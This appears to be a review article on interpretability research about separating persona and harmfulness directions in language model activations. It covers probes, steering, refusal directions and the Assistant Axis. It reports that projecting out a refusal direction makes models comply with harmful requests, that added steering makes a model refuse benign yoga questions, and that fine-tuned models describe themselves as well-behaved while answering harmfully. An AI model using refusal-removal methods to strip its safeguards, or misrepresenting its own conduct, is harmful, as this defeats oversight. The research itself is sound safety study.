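# Separability of persona and harmfulness representations in language model activations

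## Directions in activations, roles and harmful content

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Researchers can read some properties of a text from its activations, such as its language, its sentiment or whether a statement is true. For safety, it also matters which character the model is playing and whether the content is harmful. The separability of persona and harmfulness is the question of whether these two properties are represented in different places in the activations, so that researchers can measure or change the character without also measuring or changing the harmfulness.

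A model might give four answers. In its default character, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be, it explains how to descale a kettle in one answer and how to run a ransomware attack in another. When told to play a pirate, it gives a recipe for fish stew, and when told to play a villain, it explains how to run the same attack.

A monitor that detects only the role treats the assistant's ransomware advice like its harmless answer about the kettle, so it misses harmful help given in the model's usual voice. It also flags the harmless stew answer, given in another role, as readily as the villain's ransomware advice. A monitor that detects only harm catches both ransomware answers but cannot tell them apart. This matters for choosing a remedy, because pulling the model back towards its default character might help with the villain's answer, but the assistant's answer already comes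 from that character.

All four cases have rough counterparts in measurements. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared hundreds of role-played characters with the default assistant in three open-weight models. In Qwen 3 32B, "pirate" was among the roles least like the default assistant. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it, yet the model gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. When the three models received harmful questions with no role prompt, between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of their answers were harmful, so the second case does occur, though rarely.

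### The arithmetic of directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers, typically several thousand long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it and overwrites nothing:

$$x_{\text{next layer}} = x + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token's vector separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and most work on persona and harm examines its value at one token and one layer, called an activation. Because attention carries information forward, the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request. Chat software wraps each request in a template, with a few special tokens between the user's last word and the model's first. The choice of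 token still matters, because an activation from the user's last word may not hold the same information as one from the end of the template.

The simplest way to find where a property sits is to collect examples with the property and examples without it, average the activations of each group, and subtract. This is the difference of means:

$$d = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

The result is a direction in activation space. To score a new activation, one takes its projection, the length of its shadow along that direction:

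$$s = \frac{x \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

A two-dimensional example shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, the first for how assistant-like the role is and the second for harm, and the four answers were at the invented points below. Subtracting the average of the two harmless answers from the average of the two harmful ones gives (0, 2), which points only along harm. Subtracting the average of the other answers from the average of the assistant's answers gives (4, 0), which points only along role. But if a researcher had only the kettle and villain answers, subtracting the first from the second would give (−4, 2), which mixes role and harm. The last column of the table shows the scores along this direction.

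| Answer | Point | Role score | Harm score | Score along (−4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, kettle | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | −2.7 |
| Assistant, ransomware | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | −1.8 |
| Pirate, stew | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Villain, ransomware | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1.8 |

The pirate's stew scores higher on this third direction than the assistant's ransomware advice, although the researcher might well label the direction "harm" because it separates the two examples used to compute it. Real studies can also mix role and harm on purpose. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) subtracted the average of honest personas, such as an archivist and a fact-checker, from the average of deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. This suited their aim of detecting deception across many datasets, but it cannot show whether role and harm are separable,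 because the two vary together in the examples.

A probe is a classifier that learns its direction from labelled activations instead of subtracting averages. The usual kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ is the learned direction, $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. In the toy plane, $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = -1$ sort all four answers correctly by harm. A probe trained only on the kettle and the villain could classify both correctly using role alone, but would then fail on the other two. Mahadik and Skapars give this as a general reason why probes fail on new data. The relevant information may well be in the activations, but the probe has learned to use a feature that was only correlated with it in the training set.

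Even a probe that works everywhere shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it, researchers intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a direction, multiplied by some strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Adding (0, 2) to the kettle answer at strength 1 moves it from (3, 0) to (3, 2), the point of the assistant's ransomware advice. Projecting out does the reverse kind of thing and removes whatever component an activation has along a direction, here scaled to length one:

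$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Projecting the harm direction out of the villain's answer moves it from (−1, 2) to (−1, 0), the same point as the pirate's answer. Projecting out the mixed direction instead moves it to (0.6, 1.2), which makes it much more assistant-like but leaves more than half of the harm. If behaviour then changed, we could not tell which of the two shifts had caused it.

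All of this assumes that properties lie along straight lines. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of this assumption, that some properties are approximately linear, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. The question about persona and harm requires only the weak form, and only for the properties at issue. According to the same paper, directions are rarely at perfect right angles and can drift between layers, so the clean axes of the toy plane are an idealisation.

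### Five quantities that run together

"Harmfulness" in this literature can mean several things, and so can "persona". Much of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from measuring different ones.

The role a model plays shows in its answer, so Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a response. They first had another language model judge whether the response was in character, because a model told to play a pirate, for example, may not do so.

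Here, a model "recognises" harm in a request if its activations, before it has written anything, differ systematically from those on harmless requests in a way that later computation can use. Wording alone is a poor guide to whether a model recognises harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking how to kill the lights in a room, which is harmless despite the violent verb. Recognising harm also differs from moral judgement in general. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that refusal in the open model OLMo-3 responded to roughly what a single harm direction carries, while judgements of right and wrong drew on a wider set of moral content. That causal result comes from one model, and a similar test on Llama suggested the opposite.

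Refusal is distinct from harmfulness, because a model can decline a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. Researchers usually identify refusals by searching the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and look for the representation of refusal in activations just before the answer begins.

A response that doesn't refuse a request is not necessarily harmful. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, therefore scored every response twice, once for refusal phrases and once with a separate classifier that judged whether the text was unsafe. Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant role under prompts designed to elicit harm, and found that refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly, the models still engaged with the question but redirected it to a harmless answer.

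Finally, a model's description of itself only sometimes matches its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of narrowly bad examples. Three of the six resulting models chose the description of a well-behaved AI system as their own in every trial, yet gave harmful answers to between 65 and 97 percent of test questions, counting the worst of ten attempts at each.

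### Characters from pretraining

The Persona Selection Model is an influential explanation of why a language model would have a role to measure. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set it out in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. It proposes that during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of a huge range of documents, it learns to simulate the people and characters who appear in them, including real humans and fictional robots. It says post-training, which adjusts the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, then both selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues present the idea as a synthesis of earlier thinking and don't claim it is original.

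The view explains some odd training results. Models trained to write insecure code, without being told to be malicious, can go on to express a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues reason that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer, and someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious in general. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same answers are no longer evidence that the character is malicious, and the broad misbehaviour does not appear.

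The Persona Selection Model has less direct implications for separability. If an answer's harm comes from the speaker's traits, then role and harmful answers should be correlated to some degree. They need not vary along a single direction away from the Assistant, since the pirate and the villain are both far from it and only the villain is malicious. Recognising harm in a request seems different. To predict how a saint and a thug would each reply to the same dangerous request, a model needs some representation of the danger in both cases, because the replies differ in how they treat it. The Persona Selection Model is therefore compatible with a harm signal that persists when the character changes, though Marks and colleagues do not make that argument.

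Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character accounts for. On one view they discuss, post-training could add something like a content filter that acts on whatever character is speaking. They report that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a document on producing a dangerous pathogen, with no chat formatting and therefore no Assistant turn to complete, it always changed the subject. The model avoided harm in this case without the usual role being set up. However, they put little weight on observations of this sort when choosing between views.

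### The refusal direction of 2024

Single directions became prominent in safety research through work on refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that, on separate validation prompts, did most to suppress refusal when projected out and to produce refusal when added, while otherwise disturbing the model least.

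Projecting out that one direction at every layer and token made the models comply with many of 100 harmful requests, almost all of which they had refused before. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

In the yoga reply, the added direction may have triggered a refusal, with the talk of danger following as the usual excuse, or it may have made the request register as dangerous, which then led to the refusal. The training examples fit both readings, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. The kettle and villain example has the same confound, with role in place of refusal. Selecting the direction by its effect on refusal does not rule out the second reading, since a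 direction for recognised harm could also cause refusal by acting at an earlier step. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that "refusal direction" was a functional label and that the direction might instead stand for "harm" or "danger".

Much of the later work was less careful. According to Zhao and colleagues, several papers treated the refusal direction as encoding harmfulness, and one interpreted removing it as making the model treat the input as harmless. Zhao and colleagues include a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues among these, but Arditi and colleagues had cited the same paper as evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct.

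Research since 2025 has directly challenged the view that the refusal direction represents harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases missing from earlier training sets, harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, and concluded that harmfulness has its own direction, which they read at the last token of the instruction. Whether refusal has a single direction is also disputed. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories of refusal, from safety grounds to plain inability, and finds a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. Refusal could have one direction or many, whether or not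 they measure harm.

Work on personas still uses the older label "refusal direction". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, applies it to the difference in activations between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts at the last token of the input. Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that activations at this late token reflect refusal more than harmfulness, but the two sets of prompts differ in harmfulness, so the direction may carry both. Measuring how much of each it carries would require harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

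## What separability means and how it is tested

"Role and harm are separable" can mean three things, and each needs a different test.

The geometric claim is about the directions themselves. It holds if the role direction and the harm direction are close to perpendicular. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

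Under the statistical claim, a single harm score read from the activations should separate harmful answers from harmless ones, both among the assistant's answers alone and among the villain's alone. A role score should likewise separate the two characters' answers when all the answers are harmless and when all are harmful.

The causal claim is that steering the role while the model runs should not change the model's representation of harm or the behavior that depends on it. Changing the representation of harm should likewise leave the role and its effects on behavior unchanged.

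The cosine between two directions is easy to compute, but it does not show whether the properties they represent are separable in other ways. Even if the directions are perpendicular, the score along one of them can depend on both properties. And even if a probe can measure each property independently, the two can still affect each other when the model uses them in its computation.

### Cosines and chance

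In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

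For vectors of 768 numbers, this gives 0.036, so more than 99.7 percent of random pairs have a cosine within about 0.11 of zero (*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, 2026). For 4,096 numbers, it gives 1/64, or about 0.016, which Zeng, Subramani and colleagues used as their measure of chance in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026).

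If a persona direction and a refusal direction in a model of that width had a cosine of −0.18, it would be more than eleven standard deviations from zero, making chance an implausible explanation. The overlap would still be small. The squared cosine is 0.03, so 3 percent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. If activations spread evenly in all directions, the two scores would also share 3 percent of their variance. Projecting one direction out of the other would shorten it by less than 2 percent.

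Real activations don't spread evenly in all directions. Zeng and colleagues paired text-token activations at random in three models that generate both text and images, and found average cosines between 0.36 and 0.75, where an even spread would give zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) also found similarities that evenly spread vectors would almost never reach. Some of this comes from an offset that all activations share. If the average activation lies far from the origin, every activation points roughly towards it, however the activations are distributed around it. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) credits this point to Rudman and colleagues. When Zeng and colleagues removed the offset by centring their activations, the text cosines fell to between 0.09 and 0.17. Taking a difference of means also removes the offset.

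Even after centring, activations vary much more along some directions than others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much this matters for a steering direction against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. The cosines between that direction and random directions in the whole space had a standard deviation of 0.014. When the random directions were drawn from only the eight dimensions along which the activations varied most, the standard deviation rose to 0.34. A cosine of −0.18 is therefore almost thirteen standard deviations from zero under the first method but about half of one under the second.

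Two unrelated directions can therefore overlap by that much just because both lie in the part of the space where activations vary most. The figure of 0.34 comes from one direction at one layer, and eight dimensions is a narrow choice, so it can't serve as a general replacement for $1/\sqrt{d}$. But it shows that the $1/\sqrt{d}$ baseline is too lenient, and a researcher who relies on it will very easily find "significant" relations between persona and harm.

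Directions computed from the same prompts overlap even more. Luo and colleagues recomputed their steering direction after randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as positive. The cosines between the scrambled directions and the original had a spread of 0.58, and a quarter of them exceeded 0.5. The pairs' individual differences already lay largely along the original direction, so scrambling their signs left much of it in place. According to their approximate derivation, adding more pairs does not fix this.

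Noise has the opposite effect, pulling the cosine towards zero. Each measured direction contains some sampling error, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so it makes the direction longer without adding to its overlap with another. A simple check is to compute each direction twice, from separate halves of its examples. If the two halves of the harm examples give directions with a cosine of only 0.5, a low cosine between the harm and role directions is weak evidence that they are separable.

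### Confounded examples and the balanced design

The cosine also depends on which examples a researcher collects. Suppose that playing a role shifts a model's activations by 2 units along a direction $p$, and that harm shifts them by 1 unit along a perpendicular direction $q$, with $p$ and $q$ both of length one. By construction, role and harm are geometrically separate in this model. Now suppose that 90 percent of the role-play examples are harmful, because villains and hackers are the obvious characters to try, but only 10 percent of the assistant examples are. Measured from a harmless assistant answer, the averages are:

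$$\mu_{\text{role}} = 2p + 0.9q \qquad \mu_{\text{assistant}} = 0.1q$$

The difference of means is $2p + 0.8q$, and its cosine with the true harm direction is

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{2^2+0.8^2}} \approx 0.37$$

The researcher would report a considerable overlap between role and harm in a model that has none.

The problem gets worse if the harm direction comes from the same examples. With equal numbers of role-play and assistant examples, 90 percent of the harmful examples and 10 percent of the harmless ones are role-play. The measured harm direction is then $1.6p + q$, which points more along role than harm. The cosine between the two measured directions is 0.98, so role and harm look like a single property in these data.

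If role shifts activations by $r$ and harm by $h$, and the share of harmful examples differs by $\Delta$ between the two groups, the measured role direction has a cosine with harm of

$$\frac{h\Delta}{\sqrt{r^2+h^2\Delta^2}}$$

The researcher can control only $\Delta$. If the same share of examples is harmful in each group, $\Delta$ is zero, the measured role direction is $2p$, and the cosine is zero, as it should be.

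This leads to a balanced design that crosses role with harm, so that every combination occurs. Write $\mu_{A0}$ and $\mu_{A1}$ for the average activations on the assistant's harmless and harmful examples, and $\mu_{R0}$ and $\mu_{R1}$ for those in another role. Then:

$$d_{\text{role}} = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{R0}-\mu_{A0})+(\mu_{R1}-\mu_{A1})\right]$$

$$d_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{A1}-\mu_{A0})+(\mu_{R1}-\mu_{R0})\right]$$

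Each bracket compares examples that differ in only one of the two properties. Because the formulas average the four group means, and not the individual examples, the groups need not be of equal size. Even the 90-to-10 data above would give $2p$ and $q$, although the small groups would make the estimates noisy. The four means also yield a quantity that two separate contrasts cannot:

$$d_{\text{interaction}} = (\mu_{R1}-\mu_{R0})-(\mu_{A1}-\mu_{A0})$$

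One test of separability subtracts the effect of harmfulness on the activations in the assistant role from its effect in another role. If the difference is close to zero, harmfulness changes the activations in about the same way in both roles.

The design is standard in experimental science, and some work on language models uses it. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) built groups of four prompts in which two factors, such as the attributes of two people in a sentence, varied independently while the rest of the context stayed fixed. It used some names to find the directions and others to test them.

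Groups that combine persona and harm are hard to fill. The kettle, ransomware and stew answers nominally form a crossed set, but the pirate gives the harmless answer and the villain gives the harmful one, so the harm contrast outside the assistant role is also a contrast between two characters. A better set would also have the villain give the stew recipe and the pirate explain ransomware. Harmful answers from the assistant are also scarce, as Lu and colleagues' tests without a role prompt showed. Researchers can insert prepared harmful answers into the assistant's turn, but then they are measuring how the model represents text it did not generate. Reading activations at the request avoids this problem, because researchers can send the same harmful request to every character.

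Crossing role with harm doesn't remove confounds with other features, such as punctuation. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every request in the main harmful dataset ended in a full stop, while almost none in the harmless dataset did. A classifier could separate the two datasets almost perfectly by checking only for final punctuation, so he removed that punctuation from all the prompts before measuring anything.

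A researcher who can't build balanced data from the start can select a balanced subset afterwards. *Fresh in memory* (2025) did this for probes that detect whether a model learned something early or late in fine-tuning. The probes might have relied on simpler differences, such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence, so the paper retrained them on subsets in which these statistics matched. It also retrained them on random subsets of the same size to account for the lost data. Accuracy would have dropped towards 50 percent if the simpler differences explained the result, but the signal was robust.

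### One concept, several directions

Even when the data are clean, two directions with a low cosine can represent the same concept. Llorente-Saguer studied one concept, whether a request is harmful, in twelve models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to find each direction. In the four models with ordinary chat training, he compared two methods on the same chat-formatted requests at the same layer. One method used the largest value of each coordinate across the request's tokens, and the other used the activation at the template's last token, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine of 0.3.

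Without chat formatting, the largest-value recipe gave a direction almost perpendicular to the last-token one, and projecting the last-token direction out of it shortened it by at most 1 percent. Llorente-Saguer measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The projection changed AUROC by at most 0.01 under the largest-value recipe, but cut it by between 0.19 and 0.40 under the last-token recipe.

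Taken alone, the angle might suggest that these models represent two separate concepts. That could be right, because the last-token recipe may pick up refusal while the other recipe picks up recognised harm. Llorente-Saguer takes the result as support for Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal, but he also says that his measurements are not enough to distinguish two features from two views of one feature.

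His better evidence for the distinction comes from altered models, and the angle adds little to it. Other people had published versions of these models with the refusal direction removed from their weights. His probes detected harmful requests about equally well in the altered and original models, with AUROCs within 0.003 of each other.

Another of his comparisons is harder to explain by refusal. Using the same layer, tokens and formatting, he fitted a direction that scored requests by their angle to it instead of their projection onto it. This direction also lay about 73 degrees from the difference-of-means direction, although both detected harm well. The models in the main analysis were very small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, and detection does not show which direction, if any, the models use.

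Zeng and colleagues provide causal evidence that one concept can have nearly perpendicular directions. They computed a direction for happy versus sad from sentences and another from images, then used each to steer the other medium. The two directions had a cosine of 0.02 at the middle layers of one model, Liquid, which is about chance, and 0.09 in another, Emu3.5. Yet across all three models, an emotion direction taken from the other medium was on average 95 percent as effective as one from the same medium. Directions with a higher cosine tended to transfer better in some comparisons, but transfer did not require a high cosine.

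A comparison between persona and harm can therefore mislead if the two directions are taken from different token positions. Lu and colleagues' role direction is averaged over responses, while Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction is read at the end of the instruction, so a cosine between them would mix a difference in concept with a difference in position. Computing both directions at both positions separates the two. If role and harm are nearly perpendicular within each position, that is evidence about the concepts. But the cosine between role and harm across positions reveals very little about the concepts if even the harm directions from the two positions are nearly perpendicular to each other.

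The choice of layer also affects the comparison. Llorente-Saguer's two recipes for finding a harm direction in Qwen2.5 0.5B worked best at different layers, and the angle between the two directions was 78 degrees at one layer and 85 degrees at the other. Researchers often choose a separate layer for each direction to maximise accuracy, but the cosine then partly reflects differences between the layers.

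Prompt format also affects the results. In Llorente-Saguer's tests of four chat models using last-token activations, adding the chat template raised the share of harmful requests detected at a 1 percent false-alarm rate from 69 to 91 percent. If the role examples use a system prompt and the harm examples don't, the difference in format confounds the comparison.

### Reading one property while the other is fixed

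Scores along two perpendicular directions can still be correlated, because the cosine between the directions doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed. Suppose longer answers score higher on both the role axis and the harm axis, regardless of their role or harmfulness, so that activations vary with a standard deviation of 3 along the diagonal between the axes and 1 across it. Each score then has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8.

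A more serious failure occurs when harm changes the activations differently in different roles. For example, the assistant's harmless and harmful answers might lie at (3, −1.5) and (3, 1.5), and the villain's at (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The balanced design gives a harm direction of (0, 1) and a role direction, from villain to assistant, of (4, 0), so their cosine is zero. But the villain's harmful answer has a lower harm score than its harmless one. No straight line puts both harmful answers on one side and both harmless ones on the other, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly. Geometric separability doesn't guarantee statistical separability, even with balanced data. The problem shows up in the interaction term, because harm moves the assistant's activations by +3 along the harm direction and the villain's by −1.

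Two properties can be separable even when their directions overlap. If harm shifts activations by (1, 1) and role shifts them by (4, 0), the cosine similarity between the two shifts is 0.71. A probe that reads only the second coordinate still measures harm exactly, and one that subtracts the second coordinate from the first measures only role. High overlap does make the properties harder to measure when the data are noisy.

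It is unclear how strongly real personas alter the directions of other properties. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that the same trait was represented differently in each. These differences corresponded to differences in how well probes and steering worked. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a direction that tracked a model's task preferences even as prompts changed them. Neither result concerns harm, but they show that a persona can change a property's direction or leave it still working, depending on the property.

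The direct test is to train a probe on balanced data and then score it separately within each role and within each level of harm. A successful result would resemble the one in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), where linear probes on the small models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B were almost perfect on the concepts they were trained for and no better than chance on unrelated ones.

*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a case where separability fails. A linear model trained to predict when a person's working life began predicted birth year better than the model trained on birth years did. Both attributes could be predicted from the activations, but neither linear model was specific to its attribute.

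Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) trained probes for target properties, such as the sentiment of a review, on data where each target was correlated with a second property the probe was supposed to ignore. It then tested whether the probes' scores still depended on the second property when the target was fixed, and made small edits meant to change only the second property. In three of four settings, probes with equivalent accuracy differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity to the second property.

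Correlations in the training data caused this more than any natural link between the properties. In ordinary reviews, first-person writing is unrelated to sentiment, while negation goes with negative sentiment, yet the probes picked up first-person writing at least as much as negation. Training on uncorrelated data removed the systematic effect. The equivalent test for persona and harm would be to keep a harmful request fixed, change only the character who receives it, and see whether the harm score changes.

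### Changing one property and watching the other

A model can represent role and harm separately but still combine them in its behaviour. For example, a model might refuse only when the harm score is high and the role score is close to the assistant's. Both scores could be read perfectly from its activations, but steering the role score away from the assistant's would stop the model from refusing without changing the harm score. Statistical separability therefore doesn't imply causal separability, and a causal test has to measure both the representation and the behaviour.

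The representations themselves may also interact. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and $v$ has length one, projecting $v$ out of an activation leaves the score along $r$ exactly as it was:

$$r\cdot\left(x-(x\cdot v)\,v\right)=r\cdot x$$

This holds only at the point of the intervention. The next layer receives the altered activation, and its attention and MLP may add something different along $r$. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed one refusal direction by difference of means and trained a second to be perpendicular to it. On 128 harmful instructions, projecting out either direction weakened the other in later layers.

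They proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions $a$ and $b$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos\left(x^{(l)},a\right)=\cos\left(x^{(l)}_{-b},a\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\left(x^{(l)},b\right)=\cos\left(x^{(l)}_{-a},b\right)$$

Here $x_{-b}$ is the activation when the model runs with $b$ projected out. The condition requires that removing one direction not change how strongly the other appears anywhere downstream. Wollschläger and colleagues trained new refusal directions with a penalty for breaking this condition, and found several that nearly satisfied it. Projecting out more of these directions together made Gemma 2 2B comply with more harmful requests, and projecting out four or more made it comply more often than removing only the original direction did. This supports the view that the directions act through partly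 different mechanisms.

These directions are independent as representations, but they all control refusal. For persona and harm, the condition would show whether changing the role alters the harm signal, but not whether the model still acts on that signal. Refusal is also a poor measure of whether the model recognises harm, because the role might change refusal directly. Zhao and colleagues devised their reply inversion test to avoid this problem.

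Research on personality traits shows that geometry can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, from 2025, compared three sets of traits in three model families. Directions for two established personality schemes, the Big Five and Myers-Briggs, were almost perpendicular. Their effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a set spans, was 97 to 99 percent of the maximum, compared with 85 percent for an informal collection of traits. The study then removed the remaining overlap by subtracting from each direction its components along the others in turn. This made the directions perpendicular but hardly changed behaviour under steering.

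Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found that steering one trait can still have large side effects on others after the trait directions are made perpendicular. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B along each of the Big Five traits and had another model rate the results from 1 to 5. In Llama, switching the ordinary openness direction from its negative to its positive setting raised rated openness by 3.1 points and lowered rated neuroticism by 3.5. After they made the five directions perpendicular, openness rose by 2.9 and neuroticism fell by 3.0, and the text became less fluent. Some of this could reflect the ratings, since the rating model may score a curious and cheerful answer as both open and emotionally stable whatever happened inside the steered model. But geometric overlap cannot explain the remaining effects, because the directions were perpendicular.

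Other results differ. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, making all the trait directions perpendicular substantially weakened steering, so the method removed overlap only between pairs of directions with a cosine similarity above 0.5. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that traits are causally independent, based on interventions on several at once. The disagreement suggests that causal independence depends on the traits, models and steering method, and that researchers have to measure it for persona and harm specifically.

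Steering along a direction that overlaps only slightly with another can produce much of the same effect on behaviour. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3 14B along 960 directions, adjusting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Directions with a cosine near zero to their anti-sycophancy direction had 29 percent of its effect on average, and those with a cosine around 0.3 had 73 percent. The relation may differ for other behaviours, and the directions differed in more than their cosines. Still, a persona direction with a cosine of 0.3 to harm could have a large effect on harm-related behaviour, and steering strongly enough along almost any direction is likely to change behaviour somewhat. A causal test of persona and harm should therefore include random directions of matched strength for comparison.

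A test of causal separability also needs proof that the intervention worked, because the harm signal would stay constant under a failed intervention too. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that steering with directions computed from the average over a prompt reliably changed a model's answers to personality questions, while directions from the prompt's last token did not. When the prompt also described a persona, steering had no effect at any strength, and the model answered in line with the description. If a researcher steers a persona under a strong system prompt and the harm signal stays constant, the persona may not have changed. The result is evidence of separability only if the model's answers show that the persona did change.

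## The assistant role as a direction, and how far harm goes with it

The Assistant Axis is the direction in a model's activations from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. Lu and colleagues built it to measure how far a model has moved from its usual role, whether or not its answers are harmful, so researchers can use it to study how much harm comes with leaving that role. Directions for traits such as "evil" are less suited to this because researchers compute them from malicious answers.

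### From 275 characters to one direction

Lu and colleagues worked with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from gamers and editors to oracles and hives. Each role had five system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Claude also produced 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.

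The three models also gave 1,200 responses as themselves. They answered the same questions under four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once without a system prompt. Since most of these default responses had a system prompt, the comparison doesn't confound the role with the presence of a system prompt.

GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each response was fully, partly or not at all in character. A response that still mentioned being an AI could count only as partly in character. Lu and colleagues grouped each role's fully and partly in-character responses separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. For each remaining group, they averaged the activations over all response tokens, usually at the model's middle layer. They called these averages role vectors. A role such as "robot" could have two, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

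Principal component analysis finds the directions along which such vectors differ most. If $m_i$ is a role vector and $\bar m$ is the average of all $n$ of them, the first component is the unit vector $u$ that maximises the variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u\cdot(m_i-\bar m)\big)^2$$

The second component is the direction perpendicular to the first that captures the most variance, and so on. Covering 70 percent of the variance took only four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If characters differed in hundreds of unrelated ways, it would take hundreds of components to cover most of the variance.

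The first component was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Later components were less consistent. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers, but in Gemma it seemed to run from informal roles to systematic ones.

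Lu and colleagues located the default assistant in this space. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the positions of the most extreme roles, the assistant was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On the other nine components they checked, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. They had computed the components from the roles alone, so the method did not force the assistant into an extreme position on the first one.

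This suggested a simpler direction, the difference of means:

$$a=\mu_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for one role, using only responses fully in character, and $N$ is the number of such roles. Every role counts equally, however many of its responses passed the judge. This difference of means is the Assistant Axis. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. Some agreement is expected because both directions come from the same role vectors. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for new models because another model's first component may not correspond to the assistant.

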